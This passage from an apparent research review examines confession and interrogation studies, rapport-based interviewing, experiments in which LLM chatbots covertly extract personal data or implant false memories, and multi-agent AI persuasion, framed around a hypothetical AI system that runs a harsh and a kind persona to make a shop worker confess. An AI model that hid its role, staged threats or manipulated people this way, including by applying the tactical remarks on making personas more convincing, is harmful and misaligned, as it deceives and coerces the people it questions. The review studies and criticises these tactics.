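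The researchers tested two tactics, minimization and a "deal", and used one, both or neither on each student. With minimization, the experimenter expressed sympathy, offered excuses and suggested that signing was in the student's interest. With the deal, he said that signing would probably settle the matter quickly, though the student would have to come back for another session without credit. He also said that if the student refused, he would have to call in the professor. The results cover 296 students and exclude those who suspected the study's purpose, asked to leave or refused to share an answer.

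| Result | Neither tactic | Deal | Minimization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty students who confessed | 46% | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| Innocent students who confessed | 6% | 14% | 18% | 43% |
| True-to-false ratio | 7.7 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Minimization alone had the effect intended in interrogation manuals, raising the confession rate among the guilty by 35 percentage points, but it also tripled the rate among the innocent. Adding the deal raised the rate by only another 6 points among the guilty, compared with 25 among the innocent. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, an investigator using both tactics would get about one false confession for every two true ones. However, the statistical tests found no significant evidence that the tactics affected innocent students differently from guilty ones, so the particular danger of combining them is less certain than it appears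 from the table.

Innocent students also seem to have experienced the sympathy as pressure. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the pressure to confess at 5.24 when the experimenter minimized and 3.45 when he did not. Guilty students' ratings hardly differed between the two conditions. The shop worker might therefore feel pushed by the adviser even though every message is kind.

The experimenter told the students about an angry professor, whom they never met, and the deal let him present himself as the person who could keep the professor away. The professor's anger was invented, and one young man following a script controlled both the threat and the offer of protection. This resembles a negotiator warning that the boss will offer worse terms tomorrow. But students in every group heard about the professor, so the experiment cannot show how much the story about him contributed to the confessions.

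### Pooling 29 experiments

Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 29 such experiments in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, their review of the research for the Campbell Collaboration. They compared accusatorial methods, information-gathering methods and direct questioning, in which the experimenter asks whether the person did it or requests a signature.

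Few of the experiments included all three methods, so the reviewers used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons. If some experiments compare accusatorial methods with direct questioning, and others compare direct questioning with information-gathering, together they give an estimate of how accusatorial methods compare with information-gathering. In this main analysis, the direct and indirect estimates broadly agreed.

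The results are odds ratios. The odds of confessing are the number of people who confess divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio divides the odds under one method by the odds under another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and a result is statistically significant if its interval excludes 1.

| Comparison | True confessions | False confessions |
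|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial against direct questioning | 1.33 (0.85–2.10) | 3.03 (1.83–5.02) |
| Accusatorial against information-gathering | 0.55 (0.29–1.05) | 4.41 (1.77–10.97) |
| Information-gathering against direct questioning | 2.43 (1.29–4.59) | 0.69 (0.27–1.78) |

Accusatorial methods, which apply more pressure, clearly increased false confessions, and it is uncertain whether they increased true ones. Information-gathering methods increased true confessions compared with direct questioning, with no sign of more false ones. They also produced more true confessions than accusatorial methods did, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it doesn't establish that accusatorial interrogators get fewer guilty people to confess.

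An earlier version of the review, by Meissner and others (2012), found that accusatorial methods significantly raised true confessions compared with direct questioning. The later version included more than twice as many experiments, and the gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Most of the other effects shrank too, although all kept the same direction.

#### Which half does the damage?

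Catlin and colleagues also analyzed accusatorial methods by type. False or bluffed evidence produced more false confessions than direct questioning (odds ratio 2.98). The odds of a false confession were about four times as high with minimization as with information-gathering. Kassin and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the review, report that minimization also raises false confessions compared with direct questioning (odds ratio 2.61), but that comparison is not statistically significant in the published version.

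These more detailed results are less certain because the direct and indirect evidence often disagreed. In the only experiment that compared false evidence with minimization, minimization appeared to cause more false confessions, but the indirect comparisons suggested that false evidence did. The reviewers advise caution about the whole breakdown, so we can't use it to determine whether the investigator or the adviser would be more dangerous alone.

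Some experiments suggest that the kind half deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Klaver and others accused 219 innocent students of hitting a forbidden key. They told some students that it was just an accident and that other people had done it too, and told others that the crash had destroyed all the study's data. Students in the sympathetic group were more than four times as likely to confess. Paton and others falsely accused 120 people of stealing a gift voucher, and a friendly interviewer got more false confessions than a stern one. Both teams compared harshness with kindness, however, while the shop worker gets one after the other.

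### How much is a confession worth?

The operator of the shop's system sees only the signed statement and has to decide whether to believe it. Odds ratios don't directly show how likely a confession is to be true, so this worked example assumes that half of all suspects are guilty, and that direct questioning gets confessions from 50% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. These starting figures are invented, but the odds ratios come from Catlin and colleagues.

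The odds that an innocent suspect confesses under direct questioning are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Accusatorial methods multiply those odds by 3.03, to 0.337, which is a probability of about 25% (0.337 / 1.337). The same steps give the other figures for 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects.

| Method | True confessions | False confessions | Share of confessions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 50 | 10 | 83% |
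| Accusatorial | 57 | 25 | 69% |
| Information-gathering | 71 | 7 | 91% |

Compared with simply asking, the accusatorial interrogator gains 7 true confessions and 15 false ones. The gain of 7 is doubtful because it depends on the odds ratio of 1.33, whose confidence interval includes 1. If accusatorial methods had no effect on guilty people, the share of confessions that are true would fall from 69% to about 67%. The ends of the confidence interval give 65% and 73%, so the uncertainty about true confessions hardly changes this share.

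The estimate for false confessions matters more, but the true ratio may be below 3.03. Catlin and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that experiments with weak or contrary results may be missing, and the problem seemed to lie in the comparison with direct questioning. If the ratio were 1.83, the bottom of its interval, 77% of confessions would be true, which is still lower than under direct questioning. At the top of the interval, 61% would be true.

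The proportion of guilty people among the suspects matters even more. A human interrogator's time is expensive, which gives an employer some reason to question only the most likely culprits. An AI system could send the same pair of personas to everyone who worked that month. Suppose it contacted 200 employees, of whom 40 had taken something. On the same assumptions, accusatorial methods would produce about 23 true confessions and 40 false ones, so only 36% of the confessions would be true. The figure would be 56% for direct questioning and 71% for information-gathering. True and false confessions would look much the same to the operator, who might even take the large number of them as a sign that the system was working.

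### Students and suspects

Welner and colleagues object that this research relies on students and volunteers in staged exercises, which cannot reproduce the pressure of a serious criminal investigation. The description is fair, since 79% of the 29 experiments in Catlin and colleagues' review used college students, and 69% took place in the United States. The results also varied a good deal between experiments, so a pooled odds ratio averages rather different situations.

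The artificial setting could distort the results in either direction. Russano and colleagues expect confession rates to be lower in real life, because a suspect has much more to lose than a student accused of cheating. But ethics rules limit what experimenters can do. Drizin and Leo (2004) collected 125 proven false confessions from American cases. Where the length of the interrogation was known, it averaged 16.3 hours, while most interrogations last between half an hour and two hours. Long interrogations can also deprive suspects of sleep. In an experiment by Frenda and others (2016), participants who stayed awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession the next morning than those who had slept.

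Catlin and colleagues offer some support for the experiments. Students show physical signs of stress when accused, and a version of the cheating experiment that threatened legal consequences produced a similar pattern of confessions. In a study by Wachi and others, by contrast, police officers questioned 234 men, and none of the 120 innocent ones confessed. But those men were innocent because they had refused to cheat when asked, so they may also be better than most people at refusing to confess.

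The objection also carries less weight for the shop worker than for a murder suspect. Her situation is close to the cheating experiment, which also involved an accusation of rule-breaking, an annoyed superior and a statement to sign. She has more at stake than the students did, since she could lose her job. But she is questioned through an app that she can close, without the long isolation common in proven false confessions.

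Records of real cases do not settle how often confessions are false. Kassin and colleagues report that 13% of the people in an American register of more than 3,600 exonerations had confessed. This proves that false confessions happen when the stakes are very high, but the 13% is a share of known wrongful convictions, not of all confessions. Cassell (1998) estimated that false confessions led to about one wrongful conviction in every 30,000 convictions. Leo and Ofshe replied that nobody could calculate such a rate, because police did not record interrogations and most false confessions went unreported. The registers also leave out confessions that shops' own loss-prevention staff obtain, so the setting most like the shop worker's is among the least documented.

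Normile and others came close to testing the harsh-then-kind sequence in an interrogation when they questioned 314 students about cheating and varied the order of the tactics. Among guilty and innocent students combined, 70% confessed when false evidence came before minimization, 63% when minimization came first, and 57% under direct questioning. That ranking resembles the findings of the negotiation research, in which the harsh partner had to go first. But the order made no difference among guilty students, and among innocent students both orders produced more confessions than direct questioning.

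Blair combined the sympathetic and threatening tactics in a single speech. The experimenter told students that he wanted to believe they had only been goofing around, but that if they didn't sign he would have to assume they meant to ruin the study. The speech made no difference to how many confessed. None of the 29 experiments compared a pair of questioners, one harsh and one kind, with a single questioner using the same words, so they cannot show what the shop's operator would gain by giving the adviser a separate name.

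## Does rapport draw out more, and does it work when a machine imitates it?

Police interviewers who listen carefully and treat suspects with respect tend to get more information from them. But most of the evidence for this comes from recordings of real interviews, where nobody randomly assigned suspects to a pleasant or an unpleasant officer. A chatbot with a warm manner also gets more information from people than an ordinary chatbot does. In the most relevant chatbot experiment, however, the warm version collected fewer personal details than a blunt one. People still seem to have been more honest with the warm version.

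Rapport is a working relationship that makes someone more willing to talk. The shop worker seems to have rapport with the adviser. Her willingness to talk may come partly from the adviser's ordinary good listening and partly from her mistaken belief about whom the adviser serves.

### How a rapport-based interview works

Police in England and Wales adopted a method called PEACE in the early 1990s, after high-profile false confessions there. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, by Russano, Meissner and colleagues, lists its stages: planning and preparation; engage and explain; account, clarify and challenge; closure; and evaluation. The order of the middle stages matters most, and it is nearly the reverse of the order in an accusatorial interrogation. The interviewer explains what the interview is for, asks for a full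 account, and only then raises anything that doesn't fit the evidence.

In the United States, the push for a similar approach came from the dispute over the harsh "enhanced interrogation techniques" used after the September 11, 2001 attacks. The Obama administration set up the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, a joint unit of the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department, to question prisoners and fund research. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group (2016) reviewed the science and concluded that non-coercive interviews based on rapport are the most effective way to get accurate information. The group had paid for much of the research it reviewed, and most of the findings came from laboratories. Defense Department rules prohibit research on detainees, even observational studies, so the field evidence comes mainly from police work.

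Much of the method is about memory. In the Cognitive Interview, which the group recommends, the interviewer asks for the whole story and does not interrupt. The interviewee may close their eyes, picture the place, and tell the story a second time in reverse order. The interviewer also tells them not to guess and to say so when they can't remember. Someone interviewing the shop worker would ask her to describe Thursday's shift from start to finish before asking about the stockroom door.

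The rest is about the relationship. Laurence Alison's team at the University of Liverpool borrowed from motivational interviewing, a counselling method meant to strengthen a client's own reasons for changing. CREST's *Building good rapport in interviews* sets out the five principles the team took from it:

- autonomy, which means giving the interviewee a choice
- acceptance, or hearing their explanations without judging them
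- adaptation to changes in their account
- evocation, or drawing out their thoughts without putting forward one's own
- empathy, which here means understanding their point of view without having to share it

An interviewer can build rapport and still be firm. The team expected good interviewers to challenge suspects and show authority without becoming sarcastic, patronising or aggressive.

### Evidence from real interviews

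Alison, Alison and colleagues (2013), in *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results*, coded 418 video recordings (288 hours) of British police questioning terrorism suspects. They scored how closely the 58 interrogators followed the five principles and how constructively both sides behaved. They also measured the "interview yield", the useful details each interview produced about motive, opportunity, capability, people, places, actions and times.

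Suspects behaved more constructively when interrogators followed the principles, and constructive suspects gave more information. When interrogators were even slightly hostile or overbearing, suspects behaved worse and gave less information. According to the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, poor interviewing in this research reduced the amount of information by more than good interviewing increased it. A smaller study of 33 interrogations in Afghanistan and Iraq found a similar pattern, and some prisoners whom interrogators handled badly refused to speak at all.

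This raises doubts about the contrast tactic. If a little hostility makes people reveal so much less, an employer whose aim is to find the missing stock should drop the investigator and keep a truthful version of the adviser. The tactic relies on the suspect blaming only the harsh partner for the hostility, and these studies did not test whether people do.

Courts later convicted all the suspects in the recordings, so the study cannot show how the same methods affect innocent people. It is also easier to be patient with a suspect who is already talking, so part of the link between good behaviour and high yield may come from suspects' cooperation improving interrogators' behaviour.

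People who have taken part in interrogations give even more favourable accounts. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on a study in which Jane Goodman-Delahunty's team asked interrogators and 30 former or current detainees to recall one session. Early disclosure was 14 times more likely in sessions where the interrogator had built rapport. But the figure is based on memory, and someone who remembers a session as successful may also remember it as friendlier than it was.

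#### Listening or friendliness?

An adviser could be friendly without listening well, or listen well without being friendly, so it helps to know which draws out more information. Nunan, Stanier and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield*, had access to 105 recorded telephone calls between English police officers and their informants. They counted each officer's rapport behaviours and sorted them into three kinds. "Attention" covered encouraging noises, paraphrasing, summaries and follow-up questions. "Positivity" covered friendliness, empathy, humour and personal disclosures. "Coordination" covered agreement, pauses and explanations of what would happen next. They also counted the details the informant gave.

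Attention had a correlation of .83 with the amount of information, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Coordination had a correlation of .21, and positivity had a correlation of .19, which was not statistically significant. An earlier study of 82 interviews with people suspected of sexual offences also found no significant link between positivity and information.

The figure of .83 probably overstates what listening achieves. A talkative informant gives the officer more to paraphrase and more occasions to say "uh-huh", so talkativeness would raise both the amount of listening recorded and the amount of information given. These informants had also agreed to help and already knew their handlers, so friendliness could make less difference. Still, the results don't support the idea that a kind tone alone makes people talk.

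#### Does training interviewers help?

If rapport causes disclosure, teaching investigators to build rapport should increase disclosure. A study by Russano and colleagues followed 43 investigators from three police departments in Arizona and Kansas who took a five-day course. Students coded 149 real interrogations of suspects without knowing whether each took place before or after the course.

After the course, investigators used more techniques from the Cognitive Interview and did more to build a relationship with suspects, for instance by finding common ground. They did not become measurably better at showing empathy or respecting the suspect's autonomy, and they used accusatorial tactics as much as before. Suspects were no more cooperative, and they did not disclose significantly more or confess more often.

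Another analysis of the same interviews is more favourable to the course. Across all the interviews, suspects cooperated and disclosed more when investigators used the recommended methods. In the researchers' statistical model, the training had a small indirect benefit because it led investigators to use those methods more. Accusatorial tactics were linked to lower cooperation about twice as strongly as the recommended methods were linked to higher cooperation. In the British recordings, bad behaviour also mattered more than good. Neither study can rule out that investigators became accusatorial because the suspect was already refusing to help.

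The best approach also varies between people and over time. *Eliciting human intelligence*, a study of how police handlers see rapport, describes research on terrorism suspects in which a humble manner worked in the first interview but not in the last, when respect and trust worked better. Culture may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. In 27 recorded Dutch police interviews, the 15 Moroccan suspects tended to withhold information when officers were kind, and ultimatums involving their friends or family worked better. But in a Dutch experiment with a staged crime, students whose parents came from non-Western countries such as Morocco and Turkey made more admissions to friendly interviewers.

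The field evidence is stronger for avoiding hostility than for adding warmth. Experiments can establish causes better than field studies, and the pooled results of Catlin and colleagues also favoured information-gathering interviews over direct questioning.

### A supportive second interviewer

One experiment comes close to the adviser's position because it varied the second interviewer's manner while keeping the first interviewer's the same. Jarrett (2013), in *Forget good cop, bad cop*, describes how Samantha Mann and her colleagues asked more than 100 students and university staff to talk about their jobs. Some described a real job and the others an invented one, with three days to prepare and £5 for anyone who fooled the interviewers. A woman with a neutral manner asked all the questions, while a man took notes and either smiled and nodded, stayed neutral, or frowned and shook his head.

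Truthful people gave more detail than liars only when the note-taker was supportive, not when he frowned. His encouragement seems to have helped honest people open up, which made the liars' thin accounts easier to spot.

So a kind second person can be useful even if he hardly speaks. Mann's team did not test a contrast tactic, though, because the woman asking the questions was never harsh, and the note-taker never claimed to be on the interviewee's side against her. He added encouragement, which an honest interviewer could offer too. The stakes were very low and the experiment was about telling truth from lies, so it provides little evidence about whether a guilty person would give in to a kind partner.

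### Interrogation as a confidence game

The sociologist Leo watched American detectives at work and thought that their friendliness was mostly a trick. In *Miranda's Revenge*, which draws on the same fieldwork as his *Inside the Interrogation Room*, he tries to explain why most suspects talk even though police must tell them that they may stay silent and that their words can be used against them. In his sample, 64% of those questioned said something incriminating. He argues that interrogation works like a confidence game, in which a swindler gains someone's trust by offering hope and then betrays it.

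He compares the two step by step. A swindler begins by "qualifying" the victim, just as a detective begins by sizing up the suspect's record, personality and weak points. The next step is "cultivating", in which the detective shakes hands, fetches coffee, chats about work or sport, and describes the legal warning as a formality that everyone knows from television. He may also bring in a thick folder with the suspect's name on it to suggest that there is a lot of evidence.

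In the "con", the detective presents himself as an ally who will pass on the suspect's story to more powerful people. He describes a prosecutor who goes easy on honest people and punishes liars, and then an angry jury that will want to know why the suspect never admitted it. One sergeant drew a chart with a long sentence for suspects who did not cooperate and a much shorter one for those who did. Detectives hinted at leniency but were careful not to promise it. In the "cooling out" that follows, the detective praises the suspect's honesty so that he goes back to his cell believing he did the right thing. When one suspect said he had been conned, the detective replied that he had just been tricked into telling the truth.

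The detective is using the one-person form of the contrast tactic, like the negotiator who warns of a tougher boss. Most suspects will never face the angry jury, since plea bargains settle nearly all cases before trial.

Leo calls this pattern an ideal type, a simplified model that real interrogations resemble to different degrees, and he notes that many suspects also lie to detectives. The comparison with a swindle also fails where the law requires a warning, because the detective must tell suspects that their words may be used against them, while a swindler hides his purpose from the start.

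#### A possible reply

Supporters of rapport-based interviewing have a good answer to Leo, although Alison's team did not write its principles as a reply to him. A suspect who talks under honest rapport has not traded trust for a false hope, because the decision to speak is left to the suspect. The interviewer is open about being a police officer and, under the principle of autonomy, does not demand cooperation.

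The answer works only if the choice is real. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group's list of good practice includes encouraging "a sense of autonomy" so that the subject feels less coerced and is more likely to cooperate. But a person can feel autonomous without having a choice. The choice was real if, after a refusal, the interviewer stops asking questions or accepts that the topic is closed. If the interviewer tries a new approach instead, the talk of choice was another technique.

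### How rapport differs from the kind half of a contrast tactic

The adviser and a good interviewer might send many of the same messages. Both could ask how the shop worker is feeling, let her finish her story and thank her for the detail. The mistakes Leo's suspects made help to tell the two apart. The suspects thought that the detective was on their side, that confessing would earn them better treatment, and that something terrible would happen to them unless he stepped in. An interviewer who relies on rapport alone doesn't need anyone to believe these things, which gives a test with three conditions.

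**The interviewer tells the truth about their role.** They say whom they work for, what they want to find out and who will see the answers. They can still be friendly, because the deception comes from posing as an ally or an outsider.

**Nothing they say implies leniency.** Such a hint gives innocent people a reason to confess too, as the cheating experiment suggested.

**One condition is that nobody has staged a threat so that kindness can relieve it.** A kind interviewer could meet the other two conditions and still benefit from fear that the controller had deliberately caused. If head office really will close its file at six o'clock whatever the shop worker does, it is fair to tell her so. But if the controller invented the deadline so that the adviser could offer a way out, the offer of help is part of the threat.

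The adviser fails on every count. An honest replacement might begin by telling her that it is an AI system working for her employer, that a manager will read everything she writes, and that the same system sent the earlier message about missing stock. It might also tell her that she can stop or bring in her union representative. It would then ask her to describe the shift in her own words. She might tell it less than she would tell the adviser, and the difference would show how much more information the deception had obtained.

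The Scharff technique is named after Hanns-Joachim Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War. He chatted with prisoners, told them detailed stories as if he already knew everything, and waited for them to confirm or correct him. Swedish researchers tested the method by giving people information about an imaginary bomb plot and asking them to reveal neither too much nor too little. It drew out more than direct questions did, but no more than open-ended ones. People questioned this way also thought they had revealed less than they had.

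Scharff's prisoners knew who he was, and his method needs no promises or threats, so it can pass the test. But the person being questioned still gives away information without realising it. The three conditions separate rapport from the contrast tactic, but they don't make all friendly questioning fair. An interviewer can address much of this problem by summarising at the end what the person has disclosed and letting them correct it.

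### A chatbot that imitates rapport

A chatbot can keep producing encouraging remarks, summaries and follow-up questions, so in principle it could supply everything that Nunan's team counted as attention. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment to test whether people respond to such attention from a chatbot. No participant met more than one persona or faced an accusation.

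The researchers randomly assigned each of 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, made by combining four sets of instructions with three language models. Participants could talk about anything they liked and believed the study was about the experience of chatting. They learned its real purpose at the end and could then withdraw their data.

The benign chatbot had no instructions to collect personal information. The direct one asked for it at every turn. The benefit-based one answered the user's question first and then asked. The empathetic one, which the paper calls "reciprocal", did the same and also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judgement and assured users of confidentiality. A separate program then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from age and hobbies to health and income.

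| | Benign | Direct | Benefit-based | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details people gave | Fewest, often none | Most | About as many as direct | Fewer than direct, more than benign |
| Conversations in which people showed discomfort | – | 33.6% | 19% | None reported |
| Share of 40 confirmed cases of false details | 3 | 16 | 17 | 4 |

All the malicious chatbots got significantly more personal information from people than the benign one did. People saw the empathetic malicious chatbot as less of a privacy risk than the direct and benefit-based versions. They did not trust it significantly more or less than the benign chatbot, and they found its questions about as relevant and justified as the benign chatbot's.

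#### Why the abstract and the results seem to disagree

The paper's results section reports that the empathetic chatbot drew fewer details than the direct and benefit-based ones. The abstract still calls social strategies such as empathy the most effective because it gives weight to how little users noticed or minded, and the empathetic chatbot did best on that measure. Zhan and colleagues sum up its results elsewhere as "less but more truthful data".

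The evidence on truthfulness is good but limited. Users of the direct and benefit-based chatbots were more likely to say they had given false information. The researchers checked a sample of these reports against the details people had given the recruitment website. Of the 40 people they caught giving false details, 33 had used one of those two chatbots. But the researchers could check only facts such as age, sex and country. They also did not count how many true details each chatbot obtained, so it is unclear whether the empathetic one obtained more.

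Counting items also doesn't measure the depth of what people disclose. The malicious chatbots asked for personal data about equally often, but the empathetic one tended to ask about whatever the user was already discussing, while the others jumped to names, ages and addresses. One person wanted advice about a honeymoon. When the empathetic chatbot asked how the couple had met, the person mentioned that their mother had opposed the relationship and still did, which a list of blunt questions would probably not have drawn out.

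The shop's operator could fill in a form about the shop worker by simply asking her questions. But sympathy would probably work better for finding out about her debts, or which colleague gives friends a discount, because she would be less likely to lie or to notice how much she had said.

#### The comparison with a form

The same paper reports that only 24% of people disclosed anything on a form, against more than 90% with malicious chatbots. This comparison wasn't part of the main randomized experiment. The researchers recruited another 50 people for the form and compared them with users of the two chatbots that had been most successful at getting information, both of which ran on the largest of the three models. 39 of the benefit-based chatbot's 40 users disclosed something, as did 40 of the empathetic chatbot's 43 users.

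Besides its format, the form differed from the chatbots by telling people that giving information was entirely optional and offering a button to continue without doing so, which 38 of the 50 chose. The chatbots just asked for information in the middle of a conversation that people were already enjoying or finding useful. Some of the gap may therefore come from the form's clear offer of a choice, which honest rapport is also supposed to include. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing an empathetic chatbot that tells users at the outset what information it will ask for and that they are free to refuse.

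#### What carries over to the adviser

By the test above, the empathetic chatbot's rapport was dishonest, because it hid its purpose and assured people of confidentiality while collecting what they told it. It staged no threat and had no leniency to offer, so its success shows that a warm manner and a hidden purpose are enough to obtain personal information without a harsh partner.

A few users found the machine's stories about other people's experiences fake or unnecessary, and one asked why it wanted to know when it was "just an AI". None complained about its general supportiveness. This suggests a machine can offer patience and attention more convincingly than shared experience. The adviser would therefore be safer asking good questions than claiming that it had also had trouble with a manager.

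Larger models may be better at drawing out information. The largest of the three obtained more than the smaller ones, and people did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy, though they noticed that it asked for too much. All three were open models from 2023 and 2024, much less capable than those available now. But participants had nothing to lose and held only one conversation. An employee who has just read an accusation may be more guarded, or more desperate for someone to talk to.

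### AI interviewers and false memories

People will also talk to an AI interviewer that does not hide what it is. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Of those given the choice, 78% picked the AI. The AI's interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring and led to 12% more job offers. The result may not apply to someone under suspicion, because job applicants have good reasons to talk about themselves. But it shows that an automated interviewer can get useful answers without posing as a friend.

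Getting more information from a witness doesn't help if the interviewer planted it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime and were then asked questions about it, some of them misleading. People who answered in conversation with a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered in a survey. A week later, the number of false memories in the chatbot group had not fallen.

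A second experiment from the same research group suggests that conversation itself increases the risk of false memories. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), 180 people read an article, and some then saw false claims about it. Discussing the article with a misleading chatbot produced more false memories than reading a misleading summary.

These chatbots put details into their questions instead of waiting for the person to supply them, which the Cognitive Interview tells interviewers to avoid. The participants were witnesses or readers with nothing at stake, so the experiments cannot show how often an accused person would come to believe in her own guilt. But they make the adviser's wording more worrying. If it asks the shop worker whether she forgot to scan the batteries or the razors, and then praises her for trying to remember, she may come to remember something that never happened and give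 the operator a detailed statement that she believes.

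## Do several AI personas influence people more than one?

Several AI personas sometimes influence people more than one does, but the gains are modest and depend on the topic. In some experiments, extra personas made people harder to persuade. In most of this research, the personas were on the same side, whereas the shop worker faces two that seem to be on opposite sides. Searches have found no experiment, with either language models or robots, that paired a harsh AI persona with a kind one.

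Nearly all the participants in the existing experiments talked with several AI agents or animated characters about films, meals or public policy. Nobody had accused these participants of anything.

### A chorus

Song and colleagues had one, three or five agents make the same arguments, to test whether a group puts pressure on people even when it adds no new arguments. Each person discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with agents that shared their opinion on one topic and opposed it on the other. The paper gives the number of participants as both 93 and 94, so each condition had about 31 people.

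Before and after the discussions, people rated their agreement with statements about each topic from 1 to 6. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on average, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. The difference was statistically significant, though about a quarter of it came from people moving away from the lone agent. Three agents were more persuasive than one on video games, but on self-driving cars the number of agents made no detectable difference.

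Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents provoked reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and groups of 31 are too small to show that five agents are less persuasive than three. In *The More, the Stronger?*, people discussed two paintings with either one agent or five, and the five shifted opinions significantly more. People may have had weaker opinions about the paintings, which would have made them easier to persuade.

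In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the number of agents most clearly affected how much pressure people felt. When the agents disagreed with them, people rated the pressure to go along at 2.9 out of 7 with one agent and 3.8 with either three or five. One person said the group was "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But larger groups did not make the opposing arguments more convincing; about a third of people found them convincing, whether they came from one agent, three or five.

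Two details of the experiment make even the finding about pressure less certain. A host agent ran the discussion, and some people in the larger groups said it had pointed out that all the other agents agreed. The host could not have said this when there was only one other agent, so it may have caused some of the pressure. The people who met five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and within that group younger people reported more pressure. In the discussion of self-driving cars, the age gap could account for about a third of the difference in pressure between five agents and one.

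### A peer who gives in

In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, a staged peer named Yuu either started to favor healthy eating at the third turn or never did. There were four groups of 120 people, one of which talked only with the persuader. The experimenters measured how far people's answers about their eating habits moved on a five-point scale.

People who had chatted with Yuu beforehand and then saw Yuu give in changed by 0.625 points more than people who had chatted with Yuu and saw no change in Yuu. For an operator deciding whether to add a staged peer, the comparison with a lone persuader matters more. Subtracting the published differences from one another gives that comparison for all three versions of Yuu.

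| Version of Yuu | Attitude change compared with the lone persuader | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted first, then gave in | +0.27 | No |
| Gave in, with no earlier chat | −0.16 | No |
| Chatted first, never gave in | −0.36 | Yes |

More than half of the 0.625 points therefore comes from a doubting Yuu weakening the persuader's case. The best version of Yuu may have helped a little, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

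The turn-by-turn ratings show a similar pattern. People's acceptance of the persuader's case jumped at the third turn, when Yuu gave in. During the first two turns, while Yuu was still raising objections, their acceptance had been lower than that of people who faced the persuader alone. So part of the jump reversed the earlier effect of Yuu's objections.

People rated each message after the conversation had ended. They had practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument, which may have made them watch Yuu more closely than an ordinary user would. The friendly chat seemed to matter, because people who had it changed by 0.425 points more than those who saw Yuu give in without it. Extra conversation alone can't explain this difference, since the group that did worst had also chatted with Yuu.

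A staged "colleague" who objects and then signs might not persuade the shop worker much more than the adviser could alone, but a real colleague who kept objecting could help her resist.

### Agreement, dissent and suspicion

The pattern of agreement among agents can also change people's opinions. Lee and Lee had each of 127 participants chat with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds, and varied which agents opposed the participant. In the majority condition, all three opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed the participant and two supported them. The diffusion condition began like the minority condition, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

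On questions of fact, the united majority changed opinions fastest and most, moving them roughly 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations further than diffusion did, depending on the round. A lone dissenter changed them least. On questions of value, such as which policy to prefer, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

This measure counted the size of a change but not its direction, so someone who moved away from the agents' view counted as much as someone who moved toward it. A measure that included direction narrowly missed significance in the main statistical model. Because every participant met three agents, the experiment cannot show whether three are more persuasive than one.

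Confidence followed a different pattern, rising quickly when all the agents agreed from the start. When the agents converged gradually, it rose later but ended about 0.8 standard deviations higher than in the minority condition. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has supplied any. If so, a controller could gain more by having personas come to agree one at a time than by having them agree immediately.

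However, agents that sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted often made people suspect coordination and resist. An agent that changed sides without explanation could have the same effect. These reactions come from written comments, which show that suspicion can lead to resistance but not how often it would.

The comments also don't show whether people can tell when the same party controls several agents. The experimenters had fixed the agents' positions in all three conditions, so nobody met a group of agents that had reached their own conclusions. Some people might suspect honest agents just as readily. The signs that participants noticed were also faults in the writing, which a better model or a more careful operator could remove.

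Opposition between agents may make one of them seem more trustworthy. Some participants in the minority condition dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and saw the dissenter as more independent. It is unclear which of the shop's personas would benefit. The adviser disagrees with the investigator but supports the shop worker, so the worker might discount the adviser's kindness and take the investigator's accusation more seriously.

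### When more persuaders persuade less

An older experiment found the opposite of the result on video games. Fujiwara, Kobayashi and Kitamura (2008), in *Influence of the Number of Agents on Multiagent Persuasion*, asked 18 Japanese students to imagine that their plane had crashed in a desert. The students chose one of three items in each of six categories. For protection from the sun, for example, they could choose a hat, a towel or a parasol. One, two or three animated characters then recommended a different item and gave reasons. The number of reasons did not increase with the number of characters. Students who faced one character switched to its recommendation an average of 3.0 times out of six. With two characters the average was 1.8, and with three it was 1.3.

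Students also felt less similar to the characters when there were more of them. Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that being outnumbered made the students feel alienated and inclined to rebel. Another 18 students, who had not chosen anything before the characters spoke, accepted slightly more than half of the recommendations regardless of the number of characters.

This is weak evidence, because each group had only six students and the overall test of the decline was not statistically significant. Still, the contrast with the students who had not chosen suggests that people who have committed to an answer may feel attacked when several personas all disagree with them. The shop worker has already told the investigator that she took nothing, so three personas all telling her to confess might make her more stubborn. An adviser who seems to take her side avoids that problem.

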